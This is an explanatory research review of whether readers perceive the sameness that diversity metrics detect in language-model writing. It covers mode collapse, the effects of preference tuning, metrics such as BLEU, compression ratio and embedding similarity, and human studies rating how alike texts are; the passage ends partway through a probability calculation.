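# Do Human Readers Notice the Sameness That Diversity Metrics Find in AI Writing?

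## What it means for a reader to notice sameness

People use large language models, which are programs that produce text, to write stories, essays, advertisements and advice. Researchers who collect many such texts often report that they resemble one another more than texts by human writers do. Most of these reports rely on a diversity metric, a number calculated from a whole set of texts to measure how much they differ. People seldom read a whole set together. Someone who asks an assistant for a bedtime story gets one story, with no others to compare it to, and may be happy with a plot that thousands of other families heard the same evening. Whether readers notice sameness depends on how many of the texts each person reads, as well as on the texts themselves.

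### How a model comes to repeat itself

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. A high "temperature" setting evens out the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often, and a low one does the reverse. Another setting, top-p, restricts each draw to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, describe such settings as trading off quality against diversity, and their tests suggest that turning them up mostly varies the wording of the answers and has little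 effect on the meaning.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. They then usually fine-tune it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, in preference tuning, human or model judges compare answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind the judges prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict the judges' verdicts, and the language model is trained to give answers with high predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Researchers call a model aligned once it has gone through this training.

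This procedure can make answers more uniform even though no step aims at that. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people who judge the answers. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to take in, so they favor the more typical of two equally good answers. Suppose a prompt has four equally good answers, which the base model produces 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time. In the formula that Zhang and colleagues derive, tuning raises each probability to the power 1 + α/β, then rescales the results to sum to one. Here α is the strength of the judges' preference for typical text, and β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the base model. If the power is 3 (chosen for easy arithmetic), the four answers now appear 64, 27, 8 and 1 percent of the time, and the first gains only because it was more common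 to begin with.

To check that α is above zero in real data, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both answers had the same correctness score. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The team estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, using two different base models to measure how typical an answer was. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though, and some of the more typical ones may have been clearer.

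Mode collapse is a model's concentration on a few of the many acceptable answers to a prompt. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same one ("Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!"). Three requests for a story about a bear each produced one that began with an old bear ambling through the mist or the forest. The effect is even plainer when a model only has to choose an option. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that more than 94 percent of calls produced the same option on prompts that required an even spread of choices.

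Sources disagree about how much of this is due to preference tuning. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes the loss of variety as a side effect of preference learning, and also mentions instruction tuning. But *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, an early post from the AI safety company Conjecture, found more collapse in an OpenAI model with supervised fine-tuning than in a later one with RLHF. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides better evidence because it follows Olmo 3, an open family of models with a saved copy from every training stage. One line of models, which learned from the written-out reasoning of two other models, lost 62 percent of the base model's variety in meaning during supervised fine-tuning and only another 4 percent during DPO. A line with broader training data stood 38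 percent below the base model after supervised fine-tuning and lost a further 23 percent during DPO. The second line started from the first one's fine-tuned copy, so the two results are not independent. Preference tuning does narrow a model's output, but much of the narrowing has often happened before it begins.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines mode collapse relative to a target population. Its measure is the chance that two independent model answers to one prompt match, divided by the same chance among the people the model is supposed to represent. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied. In the example of the four answers, the chance of a match rises from 30 percent before tuning to 49 percent after it. If real people matched 49 percent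 of the time, the tuned model would have the right amount of variety and the base model too much. On survey questions, three of the four models in the study had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64.

For most creative prompts, nobody knows how often people would give the same answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. The river metaphor is old and many people would use it too, so this figure alone doesn't show that models are more repetitive than people. The team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

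### Where the sameness lies

Homogenization is a rise in similarity between texts by different writers, or between different model outputs. It has little to do with repetition within a single text. Any reader can tell that a story is repetitive if it uses the same simile in every paragraph, even if no other story resembles it. A story can also be lively and varied from sentence to sentence and still be the same one everybody else received.

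Much of the research compares one model's outputs with each other. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to sample many answers to one prompt, average the similarity over all pairs, and repeat for other prompts. A user who regenerates an answer and gets the same one with different nouns has made this comparison on a small scale.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching to a different model reduces sameness less than one would hope, because different models also produce similar answers. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models gave the same one word for word, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the match is not very surprising. It is more telling that DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from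 unrelated companies, shared several phrases in their descriptions of a phone case.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers with AI assistance produced more creative stories than writers working alone, but their stories were more alike. The writers couldn't see this similarity because each saw only their own work. A teacher reading thirty essays on the same question is in a much better position to notice it.

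### Four situations in which a reader may meet it

Readers most often see one text by itself, which is also the situation where sameness is hardest to notice. Studies imitate it with single-text ratings, in which a reader scores one story for quality or originality without comparing it with others from the same source. Suppose two sources supply five stories each, and every story earns 7 out of 10. The first source wrote a ghost story, a courtroom drama, a comedy, a war diary and a fable, while the second told the same ghost story five times. Because all the scores are identical, no statistical analysis of them can tell the sources apart. Adding more readers would not help if each still scored only one story.

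The difference appears only when the stories are compared with each other. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the ten possible pairs of five stories might average 0.2 for the varied source, while all ten pairs from the repetitive source score 1. Someone who read all five copies in a row would surely start marking them down, but the experiment would then be testing memory and comparison rather than judgments of single texts.

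Wenger and Kenett found a similar pattern when they gave standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork, to 102 people and a range of models. The models' individual responses scored as high as the people's on originality, or higher, but as a group they were much more alike. This shows that good individual scores and a narrow range can occur together outside a toy example. Software did all the scoring, so the result doesn't show whether readers would notice the similarity.

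In a side-by-side judgment, a reader says how alike two texts are, or which of two is closer to a third. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had three annotators rate each of 90 pairs of answers from 1 to 5. One pair had a high embedding similarity, 0.852, which measures how close two texts are after a model has turned each into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The annotators gave the same pair 2 for overall similarity, 3 for meaning and only 1 for form, or how the answers were written. Texts can be more alike in meaning than in form, so a study needs to ask about the right kind of similarity. A single pair also can't show how common a resemblance is, because two stories might match by chance.

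A reader who sees a whole group of texts can judge sameness better. In a set rating, the reader reads the group and then gives it one score for variety. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people read each set of five stories and scored it for both quality and diversity. Quality and diversity are hard to score separately. In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant noticed that people gave low diversity scores to varied but badly written sets and struggled with sets of more than ten responses.

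Outside a laboratory, readers mostly meet AI text in a fourth way. They read many texts over months, on different subjects, and nobody asks them to compare the texts. Whether they notice sameness then depends on how well they remember what they read earlier. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, remark that a plot twist may look inventive in the first output and mechanical after ten more, and suggest that this is why studies disagree about how creative the models are. A habit too small to matter in any one story, such as naming a character Elara, can become obvious over time. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) mentions that name as typical of Google's Gemma models.

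### When scores agree and texts do not

Rating convergence, a narrowing of the scores that separate readers give to different texts, is easily mistaken for a perception of likeness. Suppose ten people write stories unaided, and ten readers, each scoring one story, give scores from 3 to 9. Ten more people write with an AI's help, and their scores, also from separate readers, all fall between 6 and 8. No reader has compared any stories, and the assisted ones may have nothing in common except competence. A wide range of scores doesn't prove that texts are different either, because people disagree about the same text. Jiang and colleagues had 25 annotators say which of two answers was better, and the annotators often disagreed.

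For the same reason, studies that compare a metric with human judgments need to report how far the judges agree with one another. If annotators give the same pair very different scores, their average is an unreliable standard for testing a metric. Studies usually report the match between metric and readers as a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that both put the items in the same order, -1 means that the orders are exactly reversed, and 0 means that there is no consistent relation. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the readers' judgments of meaning, a moderate match, so the two can still disagree on many pairs.

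Sameness may be detected by both a metric and a group of readers, by only one of them, or by neither. The outcome depends on how the texts are read as well as on the texts themselves. If five strangers each read one copy of the ghost story told five times, only the metric detects the sameness, but a person who reads all five copies notices it too.

| | Readers find the texts alike | Readers do not find them alike |
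|---|---|---|
| **Similarity score is high** | Both: one coffee joke, five times over, in front of the same reader | Only the metric: two answers on one topic that readers see as different in content and layout |
| **Similarity score is low** | Only the readers: stories on unrelated subjects whose heroines all have the name Elara | Neither: five stories with different plots, characters and wording |

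## What automatic metrics report about aligned models

This report compares readers' impressions with the claim that preference tuning makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Some researchers go further and argue that models from different companies now resemble one another more than people do. Most of the evidence for both claims comes from software that compares texts, and the metrics measure quite different kinds of similarity.

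### How the metrics compare texts

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) lists four common approaches, in which researchers compare wording, grammar, the propositions that texts assert, or embeddings as a proxy for meaning. The simplest metrics count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Take two metaphors that a model might produce:

> Time is a river that takes everything away.
>
> Time is a thief that takes everything away.

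The sentences share seven of their eight words, five of their seven two-word runs, three of their six three-word runs and one of their five four-word runs. A score called BLEU, familiar from research on machine translation, multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root:

BLEU = (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.5

BLEU also penalizes a text that is shorter than its counterpart, which makes no difference here. Self-BLEU applies the same score within one set of texts, using each in turn as the reference for the others. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that sequence is seven of the eight words, for a score of 0.875.

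Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, use the name "homogenization score" for any such similarity averaged over a whole collection. With K texts there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the average is:

mean pairwise similarity = (sum of the scores of all pairs) ÷ (K(K − 1)/2)

If "The years flow past like water" replaces the thief sentence, BLEU and ROUGE-L both fall to 0 because the new sentence shares no words with the river sentence, even though the idea is nearly the same. N-gram metrics detect repeated phrasing, so they would miss a plot that a model retells in different words, and they would rate the river and thief sentences as similar.

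Comparing every pair of texts in a large collection takes a long time. Shaib and colleagues recommend a faster method, joining the texts into one file and compressing it with gzip, a standard program that replaces a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence.

compression ratio = original size ÷ compressed size

A file that shrinks from 300 to 100 kilobytes has a compression ratio of 3, and a higher ratio means more repetition. This method misses paraphrase too. A variant detects repeated sentence patterns by first replacing each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. The river and thief sentences become identical in this version. When Shaib and colleagues tested ten or so metrics on news summaries, this variant separated human from machine text more often than any other.

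For comparing meaning, the usual choice is embedding similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two texts' vectors u and v:

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The cosine similarity of the tiny vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more. Paraphrases usually get similar vectors, so this metric can detect the similarity between the river and the flowing water. But texts on the same topic also get similar vectors. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. A score of 0.7 may therefore mean only that two texts respond to the same request.

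### Why length distorts the scores

Longer texts tend to look less diverse, even when nobody would call them repetitive, because they have to reuse common words and they give gzip more earlier text to point back to. Shaib and colleagues show this with 500 news articles written by people. The full articles average 452 words and have a compression ratio of 2.62, where a higher ratio indicates more repetition. The first three sentences of the same articles average 76 words and have a ratio of 2.37.

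The same problem affects comparisons between models. StableLM wrote the longest summaries, at 133 words on average, and was also the least diverse model on most of the scores. GPT-4 offers a fairer comparison because its summaries were about as long as the human ones (55 words against 52). Its ratio was still slightly higher than the human ratio, at 2.36 against 2.28.

Shaib and colleagues then cut every summary to the length of the shortest, and the models still scored as less diverse than people on compression ratios and self-BLEU. This is a crude remedy because it discards endings, and adding a source with shorter texts means recalculating every score. Self-BLEU depends less on length than the ratio of distinct words to total words does, but the team advises researchers to report length with any metric.

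### Before and after preference tuning

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained with supervised fine-tuning to models that had also gone through RLHF. According to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025), the study found that RLHF made summaries less varied in both wording and embeddings. Skobelev and colleagues add that it found no meaningful difference when the models followed general instructions, so even the early evidence that RLHF reduces diversity depended on the task.

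Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) conclude more broadly, in the subtitle of *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea*, that alignment "reduces language models' conceptual diversity". Shypula and colleagues place this paper among studies that compare models' opinions and conceptual associations with those of whole human populations. They consider it unclear what such a shortfall in diversity means for a model's ability to write varied, useful answers. A reader of a few stories would be unlikely to notice the shortfall directly, because it is measured against the variation across an entire population.

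The Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt. It found large losses of variety in supervised fine-tuning as well as in DPO. By the end of training, the two main lines of models kept 38 and 34 percent of the base model's variety, as measured with embeddings. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning or DPO, kept 93 percent on average, but they were much worse at some tasks. They solved 50 to 61 percent of a set of school math problems, while the two fully trained models solved 93 and 80 percent.

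The results for stories matter most to what readers notice. In the model line that learned from written-out reasoning, the average embedding distance between stories for the same prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different texts a set amounts to, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 for 16 stories. A model acting as judge still preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. These figures suggest that someone who read all 16 would find well-written stories with varied vocabulary but only a few underlying ideas. However, a test of whether the stories' statements contradicted one another still found logically distinct narratives, which suggests more variety than that.

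Some of the lost variety is harmless, because a base model's wrong answers vary widely and alignment removes some of them. Karouzos and colleagues isolated this effect by repeating the measurement on correct answers alone. In a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the drop remained. In one of the programming tests, less than 10 percent remained, so nearly all of the apparent collapse came from the removal of mistakes. Stories have no correct answer, so this method can't measure how much of their narrowing is a similar improvement.

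### Similarity within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* contains the best-known figures on finished models. Jiang and colleagues selected 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each one from every model. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. One model's answers to the same prompt had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, the pair with the matching phone-case phrases, scored 0.81.

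The team also tried min-p sampling, which rules out tokens far less likely than the top candidate and so permits a higher temperature. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. The study doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because it doesn't compare models before and after tuning, and Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. Shared training data or text from other models could produce the same pattern.

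For comparison, the original study reports that answers to unrelated prompts have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look enormous. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any competent writer who stays on topic would exceed that baseline. They re-examined answers from 43 of the original models, looking only at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Of these pairs, 20 or 32 percent also exceeded 0.8, depending on how an idea was identified. The original study's figure of 61 percent is still two to three times as high, so staying on topic doesn't explain all of the similarity, but it leaves much less to explain than the first comparison suggested.

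The evidence that different models are hard to tell apart needs a similar correction. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers across 25 models and found that about eight models had contributed to them. If each model's answers resembled only one another, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that about 22 models would appear if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is closer to complete separation than to a complete mixture, though nobody knows how many people would appear if the same test were run on 25 of them.

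*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* does include human answers, and compares pairs of models with pairs of people in several languages. Of 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the average pair of people. The other eight all included one of two very small models whose answers outside English often made no sense. This supports the claim that models are more alike than people, but it also shows a weakness in the metric, which counts incoherent writing as diverse.

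### Newer models against older ones

Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, examined three years of models. Qiu and colleagues summarize the finding as a fall in the embedding distance between different models from 2023 to 2026, meaning that newer models were more alike by that measure. Qiu and colleagues then checked the trend with 25 metrics on five model families, using one model per family per year from 2024 to 2026. Among the metrics that changed significantly, 17 of 22 showed each model's own answers becoming more alike, while 14 of 21 showed different models becoming less alike. Embeddings did show the models converging, but many measures of wording and presentation did not.

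They also compared 18 models on 279 prompts, with 30 answers from each model to each prompt. They score the overlap between two models using three average distances: between answers from one model (W), between different models' answers to the same prompt (B), and between answers paired at random across all prompts and models (R).

overlap = (R − B) ÷ (R − W)

A value of 1 means that two models' answers to a prompt differ no more than one model's own answers do, and a value of 0 means that they are as far apart as a random pair of answers. Embedding similarity gave 0.905 and BLEU gave 0.341. For the stock phrases that open and close an answer, the values were 0.115 and 0.101. These values suggest that a person who asked several assistants the same question would get similar content from all of them but could still tell their styles apart.

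Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared generations by grammar. They gave models headlines from the *New York Times*, together with the first three words of each article, and had them write the opening paragraph. The older group consisted of base models from 2023, such as LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral. The newer group had instruction tuning and included GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and LLaMA 3.3. A detailed computer grammar of English then sorted every construction and every word into types. To measure variety, the team used two indices that ecologists apply to species, where p is the share of each type:

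Shannon index = −Σ p ln p

Simpson index = 1 − Σ p²

The Simpson index is the chance that two random draws belong to different types. It is 0.5 for two equally common types and 0.18 for a 90–10 split. The Shannon index is more sensitive to rare types.

The journalists used a wider range of constructions than any model, and their range hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. The newer models had a narrower range than the older ones in both grammar and types of word. The drop was larger for types of word, where the 2023 models had been more varied than the journalists. Gude and colleagues suggest that newer models avoid names, dates and quantities, perhaps to reduce the risk of false statements. A newspaper reader might notice that the writing is vague before noticing that it is repetitive.

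The comparison can't show that preference tuning caused the change, because model size, training data and prompts changed too. The base models continued a text, whereas the newer ones received instructions to act as a professional journalist. The newer models also wrote longer sentences, about 22 to 29 tokens compared with 18 to 20 for the base models. The indices measure the range of grammar in the whole collection, a range that could shrink even if no two articles had similar content.

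### Counting only good outputs

Shypula and colleagues dispute the usual conclusion that preference tuning reduces diversity. They measure what they call effective semantic diversity, which counts variety only among outputs good enough to use, because random strings of letters are extremely diverse but useless. A program qualifies only if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result. Two programs count as the same if they give identical results on all the tests, however different their code looks.

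effective diversity = number of distinct working programs ÷ number of all programs

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs. Eight work, and each of those does something different, so the model scores 8/32, or 0.25. A tuned model also writes 32 programs, of which 24 work, but these do only 12 different things. It scores 12/32, or 0.375, although half of its working programs are duplicates.

Shypula and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with different kinds of training on 108 open-ended programming tasks. They express the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, and treat anything above 0.8 as large. Preference-tuned models beat those with supervised fine-tuning alone by 0.77 on effective diversity but fell behind by 1.86 on an embedding-based metric that ignores quality. Their advantage on effective diversity came from writing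 more programs that worked, although they produced more duplicates among those programs.

For stories there is no such bar. The team took 100 creative writing prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, rate each story's quality and judge how far pairs of stories overlapped in concept and theme. Each rating lies between 0 and 1, and the distance between two stories is:

distance = quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

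Two rough stories, each with a quality of 0.5, get a distance of 0.2 if their similarity is 0.2. Two polished stories, each with a quality of 0.9, get a distance of 0.324 even if their similarity is 0.6. The polished pair counts as more diverse, though its stories are much more alike.

This feature of the formula probably explains much of the result for stories. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning raised effective diversity by 1.54 standard deviations and variety of wording by 1.48, but lowered the judge's unweighted diversity score by 2.39. These are differences between averages over many prompts, so they don't show how large a gap would look to someone reading two stories. The quality ratings come from an aligned model as well, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn that such judges prefer text resembling their own.

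The study's findings on stories therefore match those of opposing studies, and the disagreement is over what a diversity metric should count. Someone who requests 32 programs and discards the failures should get more distinct working ones from a preference-tuned model than from one with only supervised fine-tuning. But someone who compares two stories from the preference-tuned model should still find them more alike than two from the other model.

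### Whether the numbers track style or ideas

Another objection is that the spread of embeddings can reflect how texts are written as well as what they propose. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, first with a plain request and then with five rewordings. When one rewording told each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions the embeddings spread in, rose from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models' answers.

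When a language model labeled the main idea of each answer, however, the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the classifiable answers to about 35 percent. But the share of answers that the labeler couldn't classify roughly doubled, which makes the count of ideas uncertain too. Someone who looked only at the embeddings would have expected readers to find far more variety than the idea labels support.

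A shared style can also make different ideas look similar. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no such effect when the prompts were unrelated. Answers by the same model had a similarity of 0.111, and answers by different models had a similarity of 0.109. Within a single topic, they say, nobody can separate the effect of style from that of ideas without a matched set of human answers.

If high embedding similarity mainly reflects shared ideas, people who read several answers to one prompt should complain that the content repeats itself, and switching to another assistant should add little variety. If it mainly reflects the topic and a common way of writing, readers should be able to point to different ideas in the answers, though they may feel that the same person wrote them all.

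## Studies that ask people how alike two texts are

Researchers can test what a similarity score means to readers by asking people how alike two answers are. Qiu and colleagues did this with 90 pairs of answers from the collection behind *Artificial Hivemind*, with both answers in each pair responding to the same open-ended request. The pairs covered a wide range of embedding similarity, excluding the most extreme 5 percent at each end. Too few pairs differed in formatting, such as headings and bullet points, so the researchers reformatted some answers while trying to keep the content the same.

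Eight fluent English speakers from a university community rated the pairs, with three people assigned to each pair. In the first round, they scored overall similarity from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical). The instructions asked them to imagine that they had received both answers to a question of their own. A day later, they scored the same pairs separately for meaning (what the answers say) and form (how they say it). They didn't see these criteria until the second round began. But the first-round instructions mentioned content, layout, wording and tone, so the overall scores weren't completely unprompted.

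### Meaning matters most, but so does layout

Answers with the same content often have the same layout too, which makes it hard to tell which of the two affects the overall score. Qiu and colleagues dealt with this by calculating partial correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree after removing whatever a third ranking explains. For overall similarity (O), form (F) and meaning (M), where r is the ordinary correlation between two of them, the formula is:

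partial correlation of O and F = (r_OF − r_OM × r_FM) ÷ √((1 − r_OM²) × (1 − r_FM²))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that overall scores correlate at 0.8 with meaning and 0.5 with form, and that meaning and form correlate at 0.4 with each other. The partial correlation between overall scores and form, controlling for meaning, is then (0.5 − 0.32) ÷ √(0.36 × 0.84), or about 0.33. Some of the original 0.5 arose only because texts with similar content tend to have similar layouts.

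In the real ratings, the partial correlation with overall similarity was 0.714 for meaning and 0.326 for form. Readers therefore judged similarity mostly by what the answers said, but two answers with the same content seemed more alike if they also had a similar form.

A small test within the study gives more direct evidence that layout influences how similar people judge texts to be. Qiu and colleagues took three pairs of answers with little content in common and added headings, bullet points, emphasis, and stock opening and closing lines to both answers in each pair. All eight raters scored the edited pairs. Average meaning scores were 1.75 to 2.50, below the 2.62 for ordinary pairs with low embedding similarity, but form scores were much higher, at 3.63 to 4.13 compared with 2.72. On overall similarity, one edited pair matched the ordinary average of 2.13 and the others reached 2.50 and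 2.63, although all three should have scored below that average if only content mattered. Three pairs are too few to say how large the effect is, and the ordinary pairs contained different texts.

Lists seem to account for much of what people meant by form. The form scores had a correlation of 0.590 with whether both answers used a list, 0.412 with similarity in length, and 0.389 with the use of headings. Raters apparently gave little weight to stock openings ("That's a great question") and closings ("I hope this helps") when judging whether two answers were alike, although these phrases are among the most familiar habits of AI assistants. Their correlations with the form scores were −0.007 and 0.028.

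### Why a high embedding score can mislead

The moderate correlation of 0.417 between embedding similarity and judged meaning was lower than the figure for a metric that works sentence by sentence, which reached 0.606. That metric uses the same embedding model but compares each sentence in one answer with every sentence in the other and keeps the best match. It averages the best matches for the first answer (P) and for the second (R), then combines them:

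sentence-level similarity = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Suppose a short answer makes three points, and a long answer makes the same three plus ten others. The short answer's sentences all have close matches in the long one, so P might be 0.9. Many of the long answer's sentences have no close match in the short one, so R might be 0.5, which gives a combined score of 0.64. A single vector for each answer may mostly reflect the shared topic and miss the ten extra points.

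BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, also did better than embeddings on meaning, at 0.538, even though it can't detect paraphrases. This is probably because both answers in every pair dealt with the same topic, so the embeddings' ability to detect topics didn't help much, and repeated phrases were a better sign that two answers made the same specific points.

The ranking of these metrics is uncertain. With 90 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.220 to 0.586 for embeddings and from 0.462 to 0.722 for sentence matching, so the two overlap. Results also differ for other kinds of text, so the 0.417 for embeddings doesn't show that they are generally poor at measuring similarity in meaning. *SEFORA* (2026), a study of feedback on student essays, reports correlations below 0.1 between BLEU and human similarity scores. The best embedding method reached 0.67, but only after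 the researchers put a phrase before each comment telling the model what kind of text it was. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), people decided which of two pairs of descriptions was closer in meaning. One embedding model matched their choices 83.6 percent of the time, and another only 66.1 percent.

The correlation between embedding similarity and the form scores was only 0.140, not significantly different from zero. Embedding similarity also had little relation to the use of lists or headings, though those features mattered a great deal to the raters.

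The pair that scored 0.852 by embedding but 2 out of 5 for overall similarity illustrates both problems. Both answers explain what a linear graph is, a row of points in which each connects to the next. One answer is long and has headings, formal notation, a list of applications and a section on related concepts. The other is a few short paragraphs and wrongly defines the graph as one in which every point has two connections, although the end points in its own example have only one. All three raters gave the pair 1 for form, but their scores for meaning were 4, 3 and 2.

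The disagreement over that pair's meaning was typical. Qiu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.606 for form, 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for meaning. The raters were careful. When they saw some pairs again with the answers in reverse order, they never changed a score by more than one point, and they gave the top score in 46 of 48 ratings of identical texts. People seem to have steady but different ideas of what it means for two answers to say the same thing, so two readers can honestly disagree about whether the second answer adds anything.

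### What readers would make of the trend in models

The raters didn't compare older models with newer ones, but changes between 2024 and 2026 in the metrics that best matched their scores can suggest what they would have noticed. Each model's own answers became more alike on most of the measures that changed, so someone who asks a newer assistant the same question twice should be more likely to notice repetition than someone who did this two years ago.

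The results are mixed for someone who switches between assistants. The embedding distance between different models' answers fell by 10.0 percent, which suggests that the answers became more alike in meaning. But sentence-level distance, which matched the readers' judgments more closely, rose by 9.6 percent. Models also became more alike in their use of lists (distance fell by 39.8 percent) but less alike in the length of their answers (distance rose by 31.5 percent).

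The distance between models grew most in stock closings, by 169 percent, followed by stock openings at 85.1 percent and range of vocabulary at 78.0 percent. The raters' form scores had almost no relation to any of these three features. Models may therefore be becoming less alike mostly in ways that readers don't count as differences, while the use of lists, which readers do notice, is becoming more uniform.

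Qiu and colleagues also followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through their later training. The embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO, then to 0.164 after a last stage of reinforcement learning. The answers also became more similar in sentence matching and word overlap, but their use of headings and stock phrases diverged. If the raters' judgments apply to these answers too, preference tuning made them more alike in content, though not always in presentation.

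Both comparisons have limits. The models in the 2024–2026 comparison were fairly small, and their sizes varied from year to year. Qiu and colleagues warn that larger commercial systems may behave differently.

### Choosing the closer of two stories

People may find it easier to say which of two stories is closer to a third than to rate how alike two stories are. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) developed a test of this kind for plots. In one of their examples, Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds it and returns it to her. In the first candidate story, a man loses his backpack and finds it himself. In the second, a man loses his engagement ring and a stranger returns it. The second is closer because someone else returns the lost object, as in Anna's story. People are asked to consider each story's abstract theme, course of action and outcome, but they decide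 how much weight to give each one.

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) used the method to compare models with people. They took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to each other's ideas. The human stories were 200 to 300 words long and had at least 100 upvotes. The researchers chose stories posted within 15 minutes of each other to reduce the chance that one author had read the other's. Each of ten models wrote two stories for every prompt.

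The researchers sampled 100 triplets for the human evaluation, each with a reference story and two candidates for the same prompt. These included stories by people and by six of the models. One annotator in India and one in Nigeria judged each triplet. They agreed on 86 percent of the triplets, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices.

| Writer of the reference story | Writers of the two candidates | Triplets | Candidate that readers chose | Triplets on which both readers agreed |
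|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same model, person | 7 | Same model, 100% | 100% |
| Model | Different model, person | 28 | Different model, 91.1% | 89.3% |
| Model | Same model, different model | 18 | Same model, 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Person | Another person, model | 11 | Model, 72.7% | 100% |
| Person | Two different models | 11 | No common pattern to report | 72.7% |
| Model | Two other models | 25 | No common pattern to report | 76.0% |

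When readers compared a model's story with one by a different model and one by a person, they strongly tended to find the two models' stories more alike. The percentages imply that both readers agreed on 25 of the 28 triplets and picked the other model's story in 24 of those. Readers could also usually tell that two stories by the same model were the closer pair, even when the third story came from another model.

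The 72.7 percent is much weaker evidence. D K and Hatzel take it to mean that people's stories are less similar to each other than to a model's story. But the figure comes from 8 of only 11 triplets. The two readers agreed on all of them, which makes the judgments more reliable but doesn't add any stories. If each choice were a coin toss, the model's story would win 8 or more times out of 11 with a probability of:

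(165 + 55 + 11 + 1) ÷ 2,048 = 0.113

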